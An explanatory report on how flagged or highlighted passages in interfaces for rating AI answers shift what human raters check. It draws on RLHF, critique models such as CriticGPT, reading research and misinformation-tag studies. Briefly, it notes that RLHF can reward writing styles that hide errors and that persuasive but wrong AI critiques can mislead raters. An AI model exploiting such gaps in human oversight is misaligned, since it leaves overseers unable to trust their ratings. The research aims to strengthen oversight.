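# Highlighted and Flagged Passages in Rating Interfaces: Effects on What Raters Check

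## Flagged passages in rating interfaces

A flag is a visible mark warning that a passage of text or code may contain an error. Flags now appear in many of the interfaces where people, called raters, judge AI-generated answers, translations, summaries and code. Some flags come from other people and some from simple programs, but increasingly they come from a critique model, an AI model that reads an answer and points out possible errors, often by quoting the passage and commenting on it. The rest of the document is unflagged text, whether or not it has been checked. Designers add flags to help raters find errors, but raters may then read the unflagged text less carefully.

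### Raters and their ratings

Rating is mostly paid work, and the people who do it differ widely in skill. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used raters recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and selected for general competence rather than skill at checking facts. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used contractors from the pool that OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python and typically spent around fifty minutes reviewing one piece of code. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists train and evaluate models through Mercor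 and its competitors, at rates that can reach or exceed $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

AI developers use the resulting ratings to compare models and to train them. Comparison is the older use, as machine translation researchers have had people score translations since the 1960s. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had bilingual raters mark the errors in each translated segment and then score it from 0 to 100. A system's average score over all segments determines its rank. When two systems are close in quality, a few missed errors can change their order.

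Developers use ratings to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this method into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Raters then compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. An error that raters regularly overlook therefore doesn't lower an answer's score, and a style of writing that hides errors may even raise it.

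AI models now do a good deal of this rating, but Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people remain essential for establishing which answers are right. He also describes the design of rating interfaces as more art than science, because few researchers have studied how small changes to the screen affect raters.

Raters who work without help often miss errors. Jain and colleagues asked 475 people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The raters matched high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. McAleese and colleagues ran a critique model on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the model reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases,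 the second rater judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the critique model had selected the answers in the first group and a critique can sway a rater even when it is wrong. Still, both groups of second raters found serious flaws in answers that a paid rater had called flawless.

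Part of the trouble is that AI models write well. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to trust fluent, well-structured answers. They filled in gaps, explained away contradictions, and gave mostly positive scores even when the content was biased or out of date.

### What a rater sees

Suppose a rater must judge a chatbot's account of the Apollo 11 mission. The screen shows the user's question at the top and the answer below it, a page and a half long, with two passages highlighted in yellow and a comment beside each. The first passage gives the launch date as 16 July 1968, and its comment says the year should be 1969. The second says Neil Armstrong took over the steering during the descent to the Moon, and its comment says the onboard computer flew the lander all the way down. The rater scores the answer on a scale from 1 to 5 at the bottom of the page. In Lambert's example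 of such a scale, 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful.

The rater looks up the date and finds that the first comment is right. The second comment takes longer to check and turns out to be wrong, because Armstrong did steer the craft past a field of boulders. The rest of the answer is unmarked, but a sentence near the end says the capsule splashed down in the Atlantic, when it came down in the Pacific. If the rater skims that sentence, the answer will get a higher score than it deserves and will look carefully checked in the record.

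The rater's task varies between interfaces. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, built one where the rater can delete a flag, add a new one or change an error from major to minor before giving a score out of 100. In RLHF, the rater more often sees two answers and says which is better and by how much.

### Where flags come from

The oldest source of flags is another person, perhaps an earlier rater or a colleague. People also flag passages that contain no error. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers compared short generated texts with the longer descriptions they were based on and marked the errors. Experts then examined a sample of 20 marks for each type of error and found that slightly over half of the sampled marks contained no error. The researchers suspected that the workers had struggled to find the relevant information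 in the long descriptions and had marked as wrong whatever they could not find quickly.

Programs that detect errors are common in translation, where the technique is called quality estimation. Such a program receives the original and the translation, without a correct translation for comparison, and returns a list of suspected errors. For this, Zouhar and colleagues prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with one worked example in the target language.

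An interface can also flag sentences where a model is uncertain. One way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. Jain and colleagues had their AI fact-checker judge each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of usable verdicts that matched the most common one. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where that share was 0.62 or less, so low agreement did pick out the hard cases. The researchers used this measure to choose which sentences to send to people, but an interface could also use it to colour sentences, and a developer could run a similar test on the model that wrote the answer. A sentence flagged this way may still be true, because the flag only marks disagreement among the model's verdicts.

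Critique models go further and give reasons. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained from a GPT-4 model, attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, so its output is easy to convert into flags. A comment gives the rater a specific claim to test, which a highlight alone does not. It can also mislead the rater. In one published sample, a critique of a short encryption program, at least one comment describes a bug that does not exist. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using model-written critiques to help raters, but warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might simply defer to it every time. Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than without it.

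Some highlights show raters where to find evidence rather than warn them about a claim. The fact-checker in the study by Jain and colleagues splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, and selects quotations that bear on each claim. An interface can highlight those quotations. Such a support highlight usually appears in a source rather than in the work being rated, and it helps the rater test a claim without marking it as true or false, although the evidence may refute it. A flag marks the claim itself as doubtful. Both may be the same colour, and a rater who confuses them will misread the marked words. They also seem to work differently. Jain and colleagues found that search results and quoted evidence alone led to better-placed trust than a display that added the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence. A good result for support highlights is therefore weak evidence in favour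 of flags.

### The four cases

A passage can be correct or wrong, and flagged or unflagged, and the Apollo answer contains all four combinations. The wrong launch year is a flagged error, which the rater only has to confirm. The passage on Armstrong's steering is correct but flagged, and the rater should clear the flag. The Atlantic splashdown is an unflagged error, which the rater can catch only by reading the text. All the other sentences are correct and unflagged and need no action, although the rater cannot know that in advance. Zouhar and colleagues name the two ways in which a rater who merely accepts the machine's marks will fail, which are confirming flags on correct text and missing unflagged errors.

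Two measures describe how good a set of flags is. Suppose eight sentences in a forty-sentence answer contain an error, and a critique model flags ten sentences.

| | Contains an error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Unflagged | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Recall is the share of real errors that are flagged, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that mark a real error, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The rater sees only the right-hand column, ten flagged sentences and thirty unflagged ones, and has to read them to work out which contain errors.

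It is hard to raise precision and recall at the same time. A program that flagged every sentence of this answer would have perfect recall but only 20% precision. McAleese and colleagues found the same tradeoff in practice, since the models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. Zouhar and colleagues chose a program that favors recall, reasoning that raters can delete a false flag faster than they can search a whole translation for an unmarked error. That is sensible, but if the flags replace the raters' own search, raters will likely miss any error the program didn't flag.

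### Why directing attention might help

Readers often settle for the rough meaning of a sentence and miss an error in it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 98 students forty quiz questions, half of which contained a false detail. They warned the students that some questions might have no answer and always offered "can't say" as a choice. The students still fell for 49% of the false questions. Some may not have known the correct name, but paying for right answers in later experiments reduced the effect only slightly.

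Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviewed 21 studies and found fairly good evidence that people read shallowly, but mixed evidence on which shortcuts they use. How closely people read depended on the task and on which part of a sentence was emphasized. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues, in *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, use the term "attention capturers" for devices that may make people read one part of a text more closely. Emphasis appears to matter for the Ark question as well. Speckmann and Unkelbach report that errors in the original experiments fell from 52.3% to 26.5% when the question became a true-or-false statement that opened with Moses's name, though the change of format may account for some of that drop.

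It is reasonable to hope that flagging a passage will make raters read it more closely. Anyone who designs a rating screen or relies on its scores needs to know whether it does, or whether raters just accept the flags. They also need to know how flags affect checking in the rest of the document. If flags cause raters to catch fewer of the unflagged errors elsewhere, the effect is called displacement.

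The forty-sentence answer shows why the second question matters as much as the first. Suppose a rater's unaided detection rate, the share of errors found without flags, is 50%, so the rater finds four of the eight errors. With the ten flags on screen, a rater who confirms the six true ones and ignores all the unflagged text finds six errors, so the flags help despite complete displacement. If the flags had covered only two of the eight errors, a rater working the same way would have found two, half as many as without flags.

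## How highlighting changes reading and memory

Psychologists have been testing the effects of marked text since the 1930s, mostly because students mark their textbooks and often buy copies that somebody else has marked. Reading a copy that somebody else has marked is closer to what raters do, since raters don't choose the flags they see. In nearly all of these experiments, people read accurate text and then took a test. The results are good evidence of where people look when text is marked and fair evidence of what they remember, but only indirect evidence of whether they would notice an error.

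### The isolation effect

People remember an item better when it differs from the items around it. The psychologist Hedwig von Restorff described this in 1933, and researchers now call it the isolation effect. For example, people are more likely to recall the name of an animal when it appears in a list of furniture than when it appears in a list of animals. A highlighted sentence on a page of plain text stands out in much the same way.

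The effect depends on contrast, so it should weaken as more words are marked, and eye movements suggest that it does. In *The impact of hyperlinks on reading text*, readers were less likely to skip a word when it was the only coloured one, but colour made no difference to skipping when many words were coloured.

Fowler and Barker (1974) tested highlighting on whole magazine articles totaling about 8,000 words. Some undergraduates only read the articles, some highlighted what they thought important, and the rest read copies that those highlighters had marked. Everyone had an hour. A week later, they reviewed their copies for ten minutes and answered 54 multiple-choice questions. Mason, Ronconi and colleagues (2024) recount in *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading* that neither highlighting group did better overall than the students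 who had only read. But highlighting raised scores on questions about the marked passages, more for students who had chosen the marks than for those who received them, and slightly lowered scores on questions about unmarked text. This pattern resembles displacement, but in memory rather than error detection.

Cashen and Leicht (1970) gave psychology students articles containing five critical statements, which were underlined in red for half the class. Those students did better on exam questions about both the underlined statements and the sentences next to them. They may have paid more attention to the neighbouring lines because there were only five marks in an article. If flags work the same way, raters may check the sentences around a flag more closely than usual, and any neglect would occur further away.

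### Where readers look

When people read, their eyes jump along the line and rest briefly on most words. Each rest is called a fixation. An eye tracker records the fixations, so researchers can separate first-pass reading, when the reader first looks at a word, from rereading, when the reader comes back to it.

Marking a word seems to affect mainly rereading. Gagl (2016), in *Blue hypertext is a good design decision*, had 40 German-speaking students read 320 sentences, each containing a target word in black or blue, with or without an underline. The students spent about the same time on marked and unmarked words on the first pass, but slightly longer on marked words when return visits were included. Underlining a black word added about 5% to the total time spent on it. Making it blue without an underline added about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

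*The effect of highlighting on processing and memory* (Yeari, Oudega and van den Broek, 2017) reports the most informative experiment on whole texts. It distinguishes central information, which connects the parts of a text and carries its main meaning, from peripheral information, which a reader could miss and still follow the text. Participants read texts with the central information highlighted, with the peripheral information highlighted, or with no highlights. The researchers tracked their eye movements and then tested their recall.

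Highlighting changed how often readers went back to peripheral information, but not how long they spent on peripheral or central information at first reading. They went back to peripheral information less often when the central information was highlighted and more often when the peripheral information was. Readers gave central information the same attention in all three versions.

Recall of central information didn't change either, and it was always better than recall of peripheral information. The effect on peripheral recall is less clear, because later papers describe the result differently. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024) reports that highlighting had no significant effect on recall. *Effects of Task Instructions and Topic Signaling on Text Processing* (Zhang, Hyönä and colleagues) reports that memory for peripheral information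 improved when it was highlighted. Neither paper reports that highlighting the main points worsened memory for peripheral details, even though readers returned to those details less.

For raters, the concern is peripheral information, such as the Atlantic splashdown in the Apollo answer, which nothing else in the account depends on. If a central claim is flagged, a rater might read the splashdown sentence as usual the first time but not reread it. How much this matters depends on how often raters catch errors when rereading, which Yeari and colleagues did not test.

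Other experiments show that highlights can draw readers' eyes. Chi and colleagues (2007) compared plain pages with pages where a program had highlighted keywords or related passages. About half of all fixations fell in highlighted areas, whether or not those areas were important. How strong an effect this shows depends on how much of the page was highlighted, so it is more useful to compare fixations on the same words with and without highlighting.

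Huth and colleagues made that comparison with twelve readers. They generated encyclopedia-style texts about animals, each around 100 words long, and put a grey background behind roughly half the facts. Readers spent 10% of their time on those facts in plain text and 20% when they were highlighted. They took no longer to read the highlighted texts, averaging 52 seconds compared with 54 for the plain ones, so they spent less time on everything else. A rough calculation from these averages puts the drop at about 7 seconds, from 49 to 42.

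That shift had no measurable effect on memory. Readers answered 43% of questions correctly after plain text and 40% after highlighted text, but the sample was so small that highlighting could have lowered scores by 17 percentage points or raised them by 11. The researchers also warned everyone that the texts might contain mistakes, but they asked only what the texts said, so the experiment didn't measure whether anyone noticed one.

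### Making the rest of the text fainter

A designer can also create contrast by fading text that seems less important. Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM) uses a language model to find words that a sentence could lose while staying grammatical, then shows them in lighter shades of grey. In *Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* (2024), 24 college students read passages from a graduate admissions test, some with GP-TSM and some in ordinary print. The researchers compared eye movements on the darkest and faintest words with those on the same words in ordinary print.

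| Words | Measure | Ordinary print | GP-TSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | Average total viewing time | 291 ms | 304 ms |
| Darkest | Skipped entirely | 30% | 25% |
| Faintest | Average total viewing time | 289 ms | 184 ms |
| Faintest | Skipped entirely | 28% | 44% |

The students spent little more time than usual on the dark words. The main change was that they looked less at the pale ones and skipped nearly half of them. Skipping a word is a greater loss than not looking at it a second time, because the reader never looks at it directly.

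Students still understood the graded text about as well as ordinary print. They got 0.71 of two questions right with the graded text and 0.62 with ordinary print, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found the graded version significantly less demanding. Graded text may suit someone who wants the gist of a passage, but a rater needs more than that, and could find the task easy while leaving an error in a pale clause unread.

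Most rating interfaces leave unflagged text in normal black, so the loss there is probably smaller. The researchers had also explained the system to the students beforehand, so the students knew what they could safely skip. Even so, they tended to stop on pale words such as "however" and "therefore", on the beginnings and ends of paragraphs, and on at least part of any long pale stretch. The researchers suspected that skipping too much at once made people uneasy.

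### Links and skimming

The effect of marks also depends on the reader's purpose. Readers normally look longer at rare words than at common ones, and psychologists treat this difference as a sign that the reader has fully processed the word. Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues (2020) used this measure to study blue links in Wikipedia articles in *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*. Thirty-two people read twenty articles for comprehension and then skimmed twenty more.

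When people read carefully, they looked longer at rare words than at common ones, whether or not the words were links. When they skimmed, they did this only for links, which suggests that they fully processed only the links. In another experiment, where people could click the links to move between pages, they looked longer at rare words only if the words were links, even when reading for comprehension.

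The study compared linked and unlinked words on the same pages, so it doesn't show whether the links made people neglect the other words. People might skim a page without links just as shallowly. Skimming also always came after careful reading, so tiredness may have contributed. To measure displacement, researchers have to compare the same unmarked words with and without marks elsewhere on the page.

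Flags that a rater has to accept, edit or delete are more like clickable links than underlined sentences in a textbook, because they give the rater something to do. They may therefore have a stronger effect than the mild one Gagl found with passive marks. This is a plausible guess, but none of these experiments tested flags.

Marks also change how important a sentence seems. In *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance*, Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how important sentences were to the Wikipedia articles they came from. People gave lower ratings to sentences without links, especially further down the page. Sentence length and position also affected the ratings. A different group of readers then spent longer on the sentences with higher ratings, though the difference was smaller when they skimmed.

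### What readers remember

A meta-analysis by Ponce, Mayer and Méndez (2022) combined results from 36 articles on highlighting, published between 1938 and 2019. Highlights supplied by a teacher or researcher improved scores on memory tests and on comprehension tests by an average of 0.44 standard deviations each. A gain of that size would lift an average student above about two-thirds of those who read plain text.

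This average is a poor predictor of how highlights affect reading on rating screens. In the experiments on supplied highlights that the meta-analysis covers, someone who knew the text had marked its important parts. A critique model's highlights may be inaccurate, and they mark suspected errors, which may be unimportant to the argument. In addition, as Mason and colleagues point out, participants read on paper in all but one of the studies.

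Their own experiment, on a computer screen, was less encouraging. They randomly assigned 170 university students to highlight a text themselves, read it with highlights supplied, or read it plain. The three groups did equally well on literal comprehension, inference, applying what they had learned, and judging their own performance. Supplied highlights helped only with literal comprehension, and only among students who scored well on cognitive reflection, the ability to resist the first answer that comes to mind. The researchers suggest that these students also put in more effort and so got more from the highlights. If raters behave similarly, flags may help careful raters most, although developers probably want flags to help careless raters.

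When Zhang and colleagues underlined the topic sentences of long texts, the effect varied by reader. Some readers spent plenty of time on those sentences whether or not they were underlined. The slower readers showed signs of following the text's structure only when underlining or the task instructions prompted them to. Averaging across readers can hide that underlining may change how some people read but be redundant for others.

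The clearest evidence that marking part of a text can make readers remember less of the rest comes from language teaching. Collocations are words that habitually go together, such as "heavy rain". In *Processing and learning of enhanced English collocations* (2017), 38 undergraduates read the same text, with the target collocations in distinctive type for one group and in ordinary type for the other. The first group spent significantly longer on the collocations and did better on a test of them, but recalled significantly less of the remaining text.

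The eye movements showed that the extra time went to collocations the students hadn't known on a pretest. The two groups hardly differed on familiar ones. The researchers concluded that learning the new phrases had used up attention that would otherwise have gone to the rest of the text. If they are right, a mark takes attention from the surrounding text when it gives the reader work to do. A flag almost always gives the rater work, because the rater has to decide whether the passage is wrong and may have to look something up. A rater with limited time or patience would then have less left for the unflagged text.

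In their review of earlier experiments, Zhang and colleagues conclude that well-chosen marks improve memory for the marked information and don't affect memory for the rest. Fowler and Barker, however, found a small loss for unmarked text, while Cashen and Leicht found a gain for neighbouring sentences in their classes. These mixed results don't support a general rule that improving memory for one passage weakens memory for another. Highlighting may still weaken memory for unmarked text, though probably only modestly when the marks are few and well chosen.

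### Highlights in the wrong place

Poorly chosen highlighting can leave readers worse off than plain text. In *Harmful Effects of Preexisting Inappropriate Highlighting on Reading Comprehension and Metacognitive Accuracy*, Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez (2009) randomly assigned people to read passages with different highlighting. They confirmed an earlier finding that inappropriate highlighting (marks on material that doesn't help readers understand the passage) can impair comprehension. As the title indicates, it also harmed metacognitive accuracy, or how well readers judge their own understanding. Readers who don't realize they have misunderstood a passage have little reason to reread it.

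Poorly chosen highlights harm some readers more than others. Dodson, Freund and Kopak, in *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, divided readers by cognitive style and found that irrelevant highlights significantly reduced comprehension in one group. Skilled readers can also resist poorly chosen highlights to some extent. Readers in Yeari and colleagues' experiment remembered the central information equally well when peripheral details were highlighted, and the only drawback was the time they spent rereading those details.

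Active reading may also help. In two experiments with 30 students each, students read badly highlighted passages while either tracing the text with a finger, as if it were a highlighter, or using a real highlighter. Both techniques removed the harm to comprehension, but students still misjudged how well they had understood the text when the highlighting was bad.

Marks can mislead readers partly because readers take a mark as somebody's judgement. Jayes and colleagues describe work in which Lorch, Lemarié and Grant put asterisks around information and found that readers could come to see less important text as more important, even though they could have judged the text in front of them for themselves.

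A false flag, like the one on Armstrong's steering, is the nearest equivalent for raters to an inappropriate highlight, since both draw attention to a passage that doesn't deserve it. But a rater can check a flag, find it mistaken and trust the next one less, while a student with a second-hand textbook may not learn until the exam that its previous owner marked the wrong passages. The reading experiments therefore give good reason to worry about flags with low precision, but they can't show how many false flags a rater can tolerate.

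### From remembering text to finding errors

A reader can remember a sentence without noticing that it is false, or notice the error without remembering the sentence later. A student who reads that Apollo 11 came down in the Atlantic and repeats this accurately on a memory test gets full marks, but a rater who does the same has missed the error. A rater could also catch every mistake in an answer and remember almost none of it an hour later, because the answer stays on the screen throughout the job.

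To catch an error, a rater has to read the words, work out what they claim and compare the claim with something else, such as a source, another sentence or the rater's own knowledge. Eye-tracking measures reading well. It also gives clues about the effort of understanding a passage, but a long fixation could equally mean doubt, difficulty or a wandering mind. It can't show that the rater compared the claim with anything, which also limits its use for monitoring raters.

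The comparison often fails even when people read the words, as it does with the Moses question. Readers also struggle to notice when parts of a text conflict. *Development of Children's monitoring and control when learning from texts* summarizes studies in which researchers asked people to detect inconsistent information or predict their own test results. Children found it hard to keep track of their understanding while reading, and so did adults. A flag that draws a rater's attention to a sentence may therefore achieve little unless it also prompts the rater to test the claim, and raters may miss an unflagged error when reading normally.

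Contradictions pose a particular problem because finding one requires comparing two passages. Peterson (1992) had education students study a 10,000-word history chapter and tested them on facts and on inferences that connected different parts of the text. Students who underlined their copies and reviewed them before the test did as well as the others on facts but worse on inferences. One explanation is that underlining draws attention to single ideas and away from the links between them. These students made their own marks, and the finding needs to be replicated, but it is a reason to test flags on contradictions as well as on isolated factual errors.

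Raters also read with a different aim than students do. Strukelj and Niehorster compared eye movements during regular reading, thorough reading, skimming and spell checking, and found that thorough readers spent longer on the page and reread more of it than regular readers. Proofreaders pay closer attention to the form and meaning of individual words than people reading for comprehension do, according to research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues. A rater looking for errors might therefore be less influenced by highlights than a student. But flags could also redirect the extra rereading that a thorough rater does, so highlights might instead affect raters more.

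Visible marks attract extra looks, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to rating. Researchers have seen the effect with links, underlines, grey backgrounds and distinctive type. Zhang and colleagues explain it as an automatic response to things that stand out, which shouldn't depend on the reader's goal. Ordinary marks also affect rereading more than first reading, and this is likely to hold for a rater who works through a single answer from top to bottom. It is less certain for a rater who jumps straight to the flags, as people following links sometimes do, because that rater may read the unflagged text only briefly or not at all.

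The results on memory and comprehension make it plausible that flags could draw effort away from unflagged text, particularly when each flag takes work to resolve, and that badly placed flags could do harm. But they can't be used to estimate how often raters miss errors. A rater who looks longer at a flagged passage isn't necessarily checking it more carefully, since the extra time may go to reading the comment and deciding to agree with it.

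## Why unflagged text may be checked less

Suppose a rater confirms that the launch year in the Apollo answer is wrong and deals with the comment on Armstrong's steering, but never questions the unflagged sentence that puts the splashdown in the Atlantic. The rater may have assumed that the critique model had checked that sentence and found it correct. Another rater might know that the model misses some errors but skim anyway, because checking takes time and the model catches most of them. A third might intend to check every sentence but stop early, satisfied at having found a mistake.

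These explanations call for different remedies. Telling raters how many errors the flags miss could correct a false belief about unflagged text, but it wouldn't give a hurried rater more time. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than rating. Researchers have used news headlines to study beliefs about unmarked items, alarms and spell-checkers to study saved effort, and breast X-rays to study unfinished searches.

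### Taking silence for approval

Facebook started adding "Disputed" tags to some false news stories in December 2016. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post, so a story without a tag may have passed a check or never been checked. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether tagging some false headlines would make people believe the untagged ones more.

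In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no tags, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without tags. In the group with tags, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged false headlines 0.229. True headlines averaged 0.530 in the group without tags and 0.542 in the group with them. These differences are small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag or didn't understand it, but the rise for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the fall for tagged ones.

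The second experiment used a mark that was harder to miss, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants had all said they were willing to share political content on social media. They saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The researchers told them that Snopes, a fact-checking website, had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third saw those stamps as well as "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table gives the share of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

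| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share the false headlines without them. When some true headlines had stamps too, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. The researchers had predicted that it would disappear, because a missing stamp in that group could only mean that the headline hadn't been checked.

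Participants' answers about unstamped headlines fit this explanation. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% in the group that saw both kinds of stamp. These 38.3% were mistaken even though their instructions had said that an unstamped headline might be either verified or unchecked. A line of small print may therefore not be enough to explain what a missing flag means in other interfaces.

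Tags can do more harm than good when they cover few of the false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that average belief in false headlines would rise if fewer than a third of them carried tags, although the estimate based on ratings from the first experiment alone was closer to a quarter. Both estimates assume that the effect stays the same size no matter how few headlines carry tags. The researchers acknowledge that it may well shrink if people realize that most headlines go unchecked.

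Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* and did not clearly find it. They showed people nine headlines, six of them false, and tagged four of the false ones. A "Disputed" tag reduced the share of people who thought a false headline accurate from 29% to 19%, and a "Rated false" tag reduced it to 16%. Ratings of untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale, depending on the tag, but neither rise was statistically significant. The effect that Pennycook and colleagues reported comes to about 0.03 points on the same scale. The two estimates are therefore similar, and Clayton and colleagues say their study lacked the precision to detect an effect that small.

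In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested comments from other users instead of official tags. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false, and put a short correction under four of the false ones. Belief in the uncorrected false posts didn't change significantly. It rose by 0.04 points when the corrections had no link to a fact check and fell by 0.06 when they had one. This result makes sense if people take a missing correction as a sign that a post is true only when they think someone has been checking systematically, since people don't expect Facebook users to correct every false post. But the corrections hardly changed belief even in the posts they appeared under, so any effect on the uncorrected posts would have been very hard to detect.

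The implied truth effect is therefore probably real but small for news headlines. It could be larger for raters, because their flags all come from one program working on one document, whereas headlines are separate stories from different sources. A rater who sees comments on the second and ninth paragraphs will naturally assume that the program read everything in between. But these experiments measured belief and willingness to share, and a rater who believes an unflagged sentence a little more might still look it up.

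### How much trust silence deserves

Raters should trust unflagged text somewhat more than text that no program has examined. How much more depends on *p*, the share of sentences that contain an error; *r*, the share of those sentences that are flagged (recall); and *f*, the share of error-free sentences that are flagged.

Take 1,000 sentences, with *p* at 10%, *r* at 60% and *f* at 5%. A hundred sentences contain an error, and the program flags 60 of them and misses 40. Of the 900 sound sentences, it wrongly flags 45 and leaves 855 alone. That makes 895 unflagged sentences, of which 40, or 4.5%, are wrong. The general formula, an application of Bayes' rule, is:

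P(error | no flag) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all sentences that are wrong and unflagged. The denominator adds the share that are sound and unflagged.

Now suppose the rater believes that the program catches 95% of errors. The same calculation gives 5 errors among 860 unflagged sentences, or 0.6%.

| | Actual recall, 60% | Believed recall, 95% |
|---|---|---|
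| Unflagged errors | 40 | 5 |
| Unflagged sound sentences | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that an unflagged sentence is wrong | 4.5% | 0.6% |

Before seeing any flags, the rater should expect 10% of sentences to be wrong. Seeing the flags justifies lowering that estimate to 4.5% for unflagged sentences. A rater who lowers it to 0.6% has gone further than the flags justify, and will expect 5 errors in the unflagged sentences when there are 40.

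False flags make little difference to this calculation. If the program wrongly flagged 20% of sound sentences instead of 5%, the chance of an error in an unflagged sentence would rise only from 4.5% to 5.3%. But false flags are easier for raters to notice than missed errors. A rater who looks up the comment on Armstrong's steering learns that it is wrong, while one who skips the splashdown sentence never sees the error the program missed. Raters can therefore form a fair idea of precision from experience, but their idea of recall, which matters much more for unflagged text, may stay wrong indefinitely.

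Recall also depends on how much of the document the program examined. If errors are spread evenly and the program examines only half of the document, catching 90% of the errors there, its recall is 45%. A rater who has heard only the 90% figure will trust the unflagged text too much.

The formula implies that it was reasonable for readers in the headline experiments who saw only "FALSE" stamps to trust unstamped headlines more. Half of all the headlines were false, but only 4 of the 20 unstamped ones were. Pennycook and colleagues built a similar model, which also allows for doubt about whether anyone checked a headline, and found that a person who reasons correctly will always trust untagged headlines more. But the four false headlines gained credibility along with the sixteen true ones, and readers couldn't tell them apart by the missing stamp.

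Flags can also make a rater more suspicious of the whole document. A confirmed error is evidence that the writer, human or machine, makes mistakes, so the rater should raise *p* for the remaining sentences. If confirming two flags raises *p* from 10% to 20%, and recall is still 60%, the chance of an error in an unflagged sentence becomes 9.5%. This is close to the original 10%, so the rater has good reason to keep reading the unflagged sentences.

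There is some evidence that general suspicion spreads in this way. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a general warning about misleading articles, and it lowered their belief in true headlines by 0.12 points on the four-point scale. Hameleers and Marquart found that maliciously placed misinformation labels can also make authentic content less credible, as described in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images. A rater who sees many flags might therefore check the unflagged text more closely, or mark the whole answer down without checking it.

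### Saving effort

A rater who correctly estimates the flags' recall can still neglect unflagged text, because checking takes time. Suppose that each of the 1,000 sentences takes a minute to check and that a check always shows whether the sentence contains an error. Without flags, the rater finds an error every 10 minutes on average. With flags, the average is less than 2 minutes for flagged sentences and 22 minutes for unflagged ones. A rater who believes that the program catches 95% of errors will expect to spend almost three hours on unflagged text for each error found.

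A rater paid by the task has little reason to keep checking after the flagged passages, even if they know the correct figure. Stopping there may therefore be a sensible response to how the work is paid, even if it looks careless. The developer who uses the ratings may not want 40 errors left in place, however.

Psychologists who study alarms, following Joachim Meyer's work in the early 2000s, distinguish two ways of depending on them. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is taking less care when it doesn't. A person who leaves the building whenever the smoke alarm goes off is complying, and a person who leaves the stove unattended because the alarm is quiet is relying on it. A rater complies by accepting the comment about Armstrong's steering and relies by skipping the unflagged splashdown sentence.

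Different failures may damage raters' trust in flags and their trust in unflagged text. Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for equipment faults with the help of an automatic alert. When the alert often missed faults, people watched the gauges themselves and did worse at their other tasks. When it often gave false alarms, they responded less readily to it. This suggests that raters who see false flags would mainly learn to ignore flags, and that they would go back to checking unflagged text only if the system missed errors.

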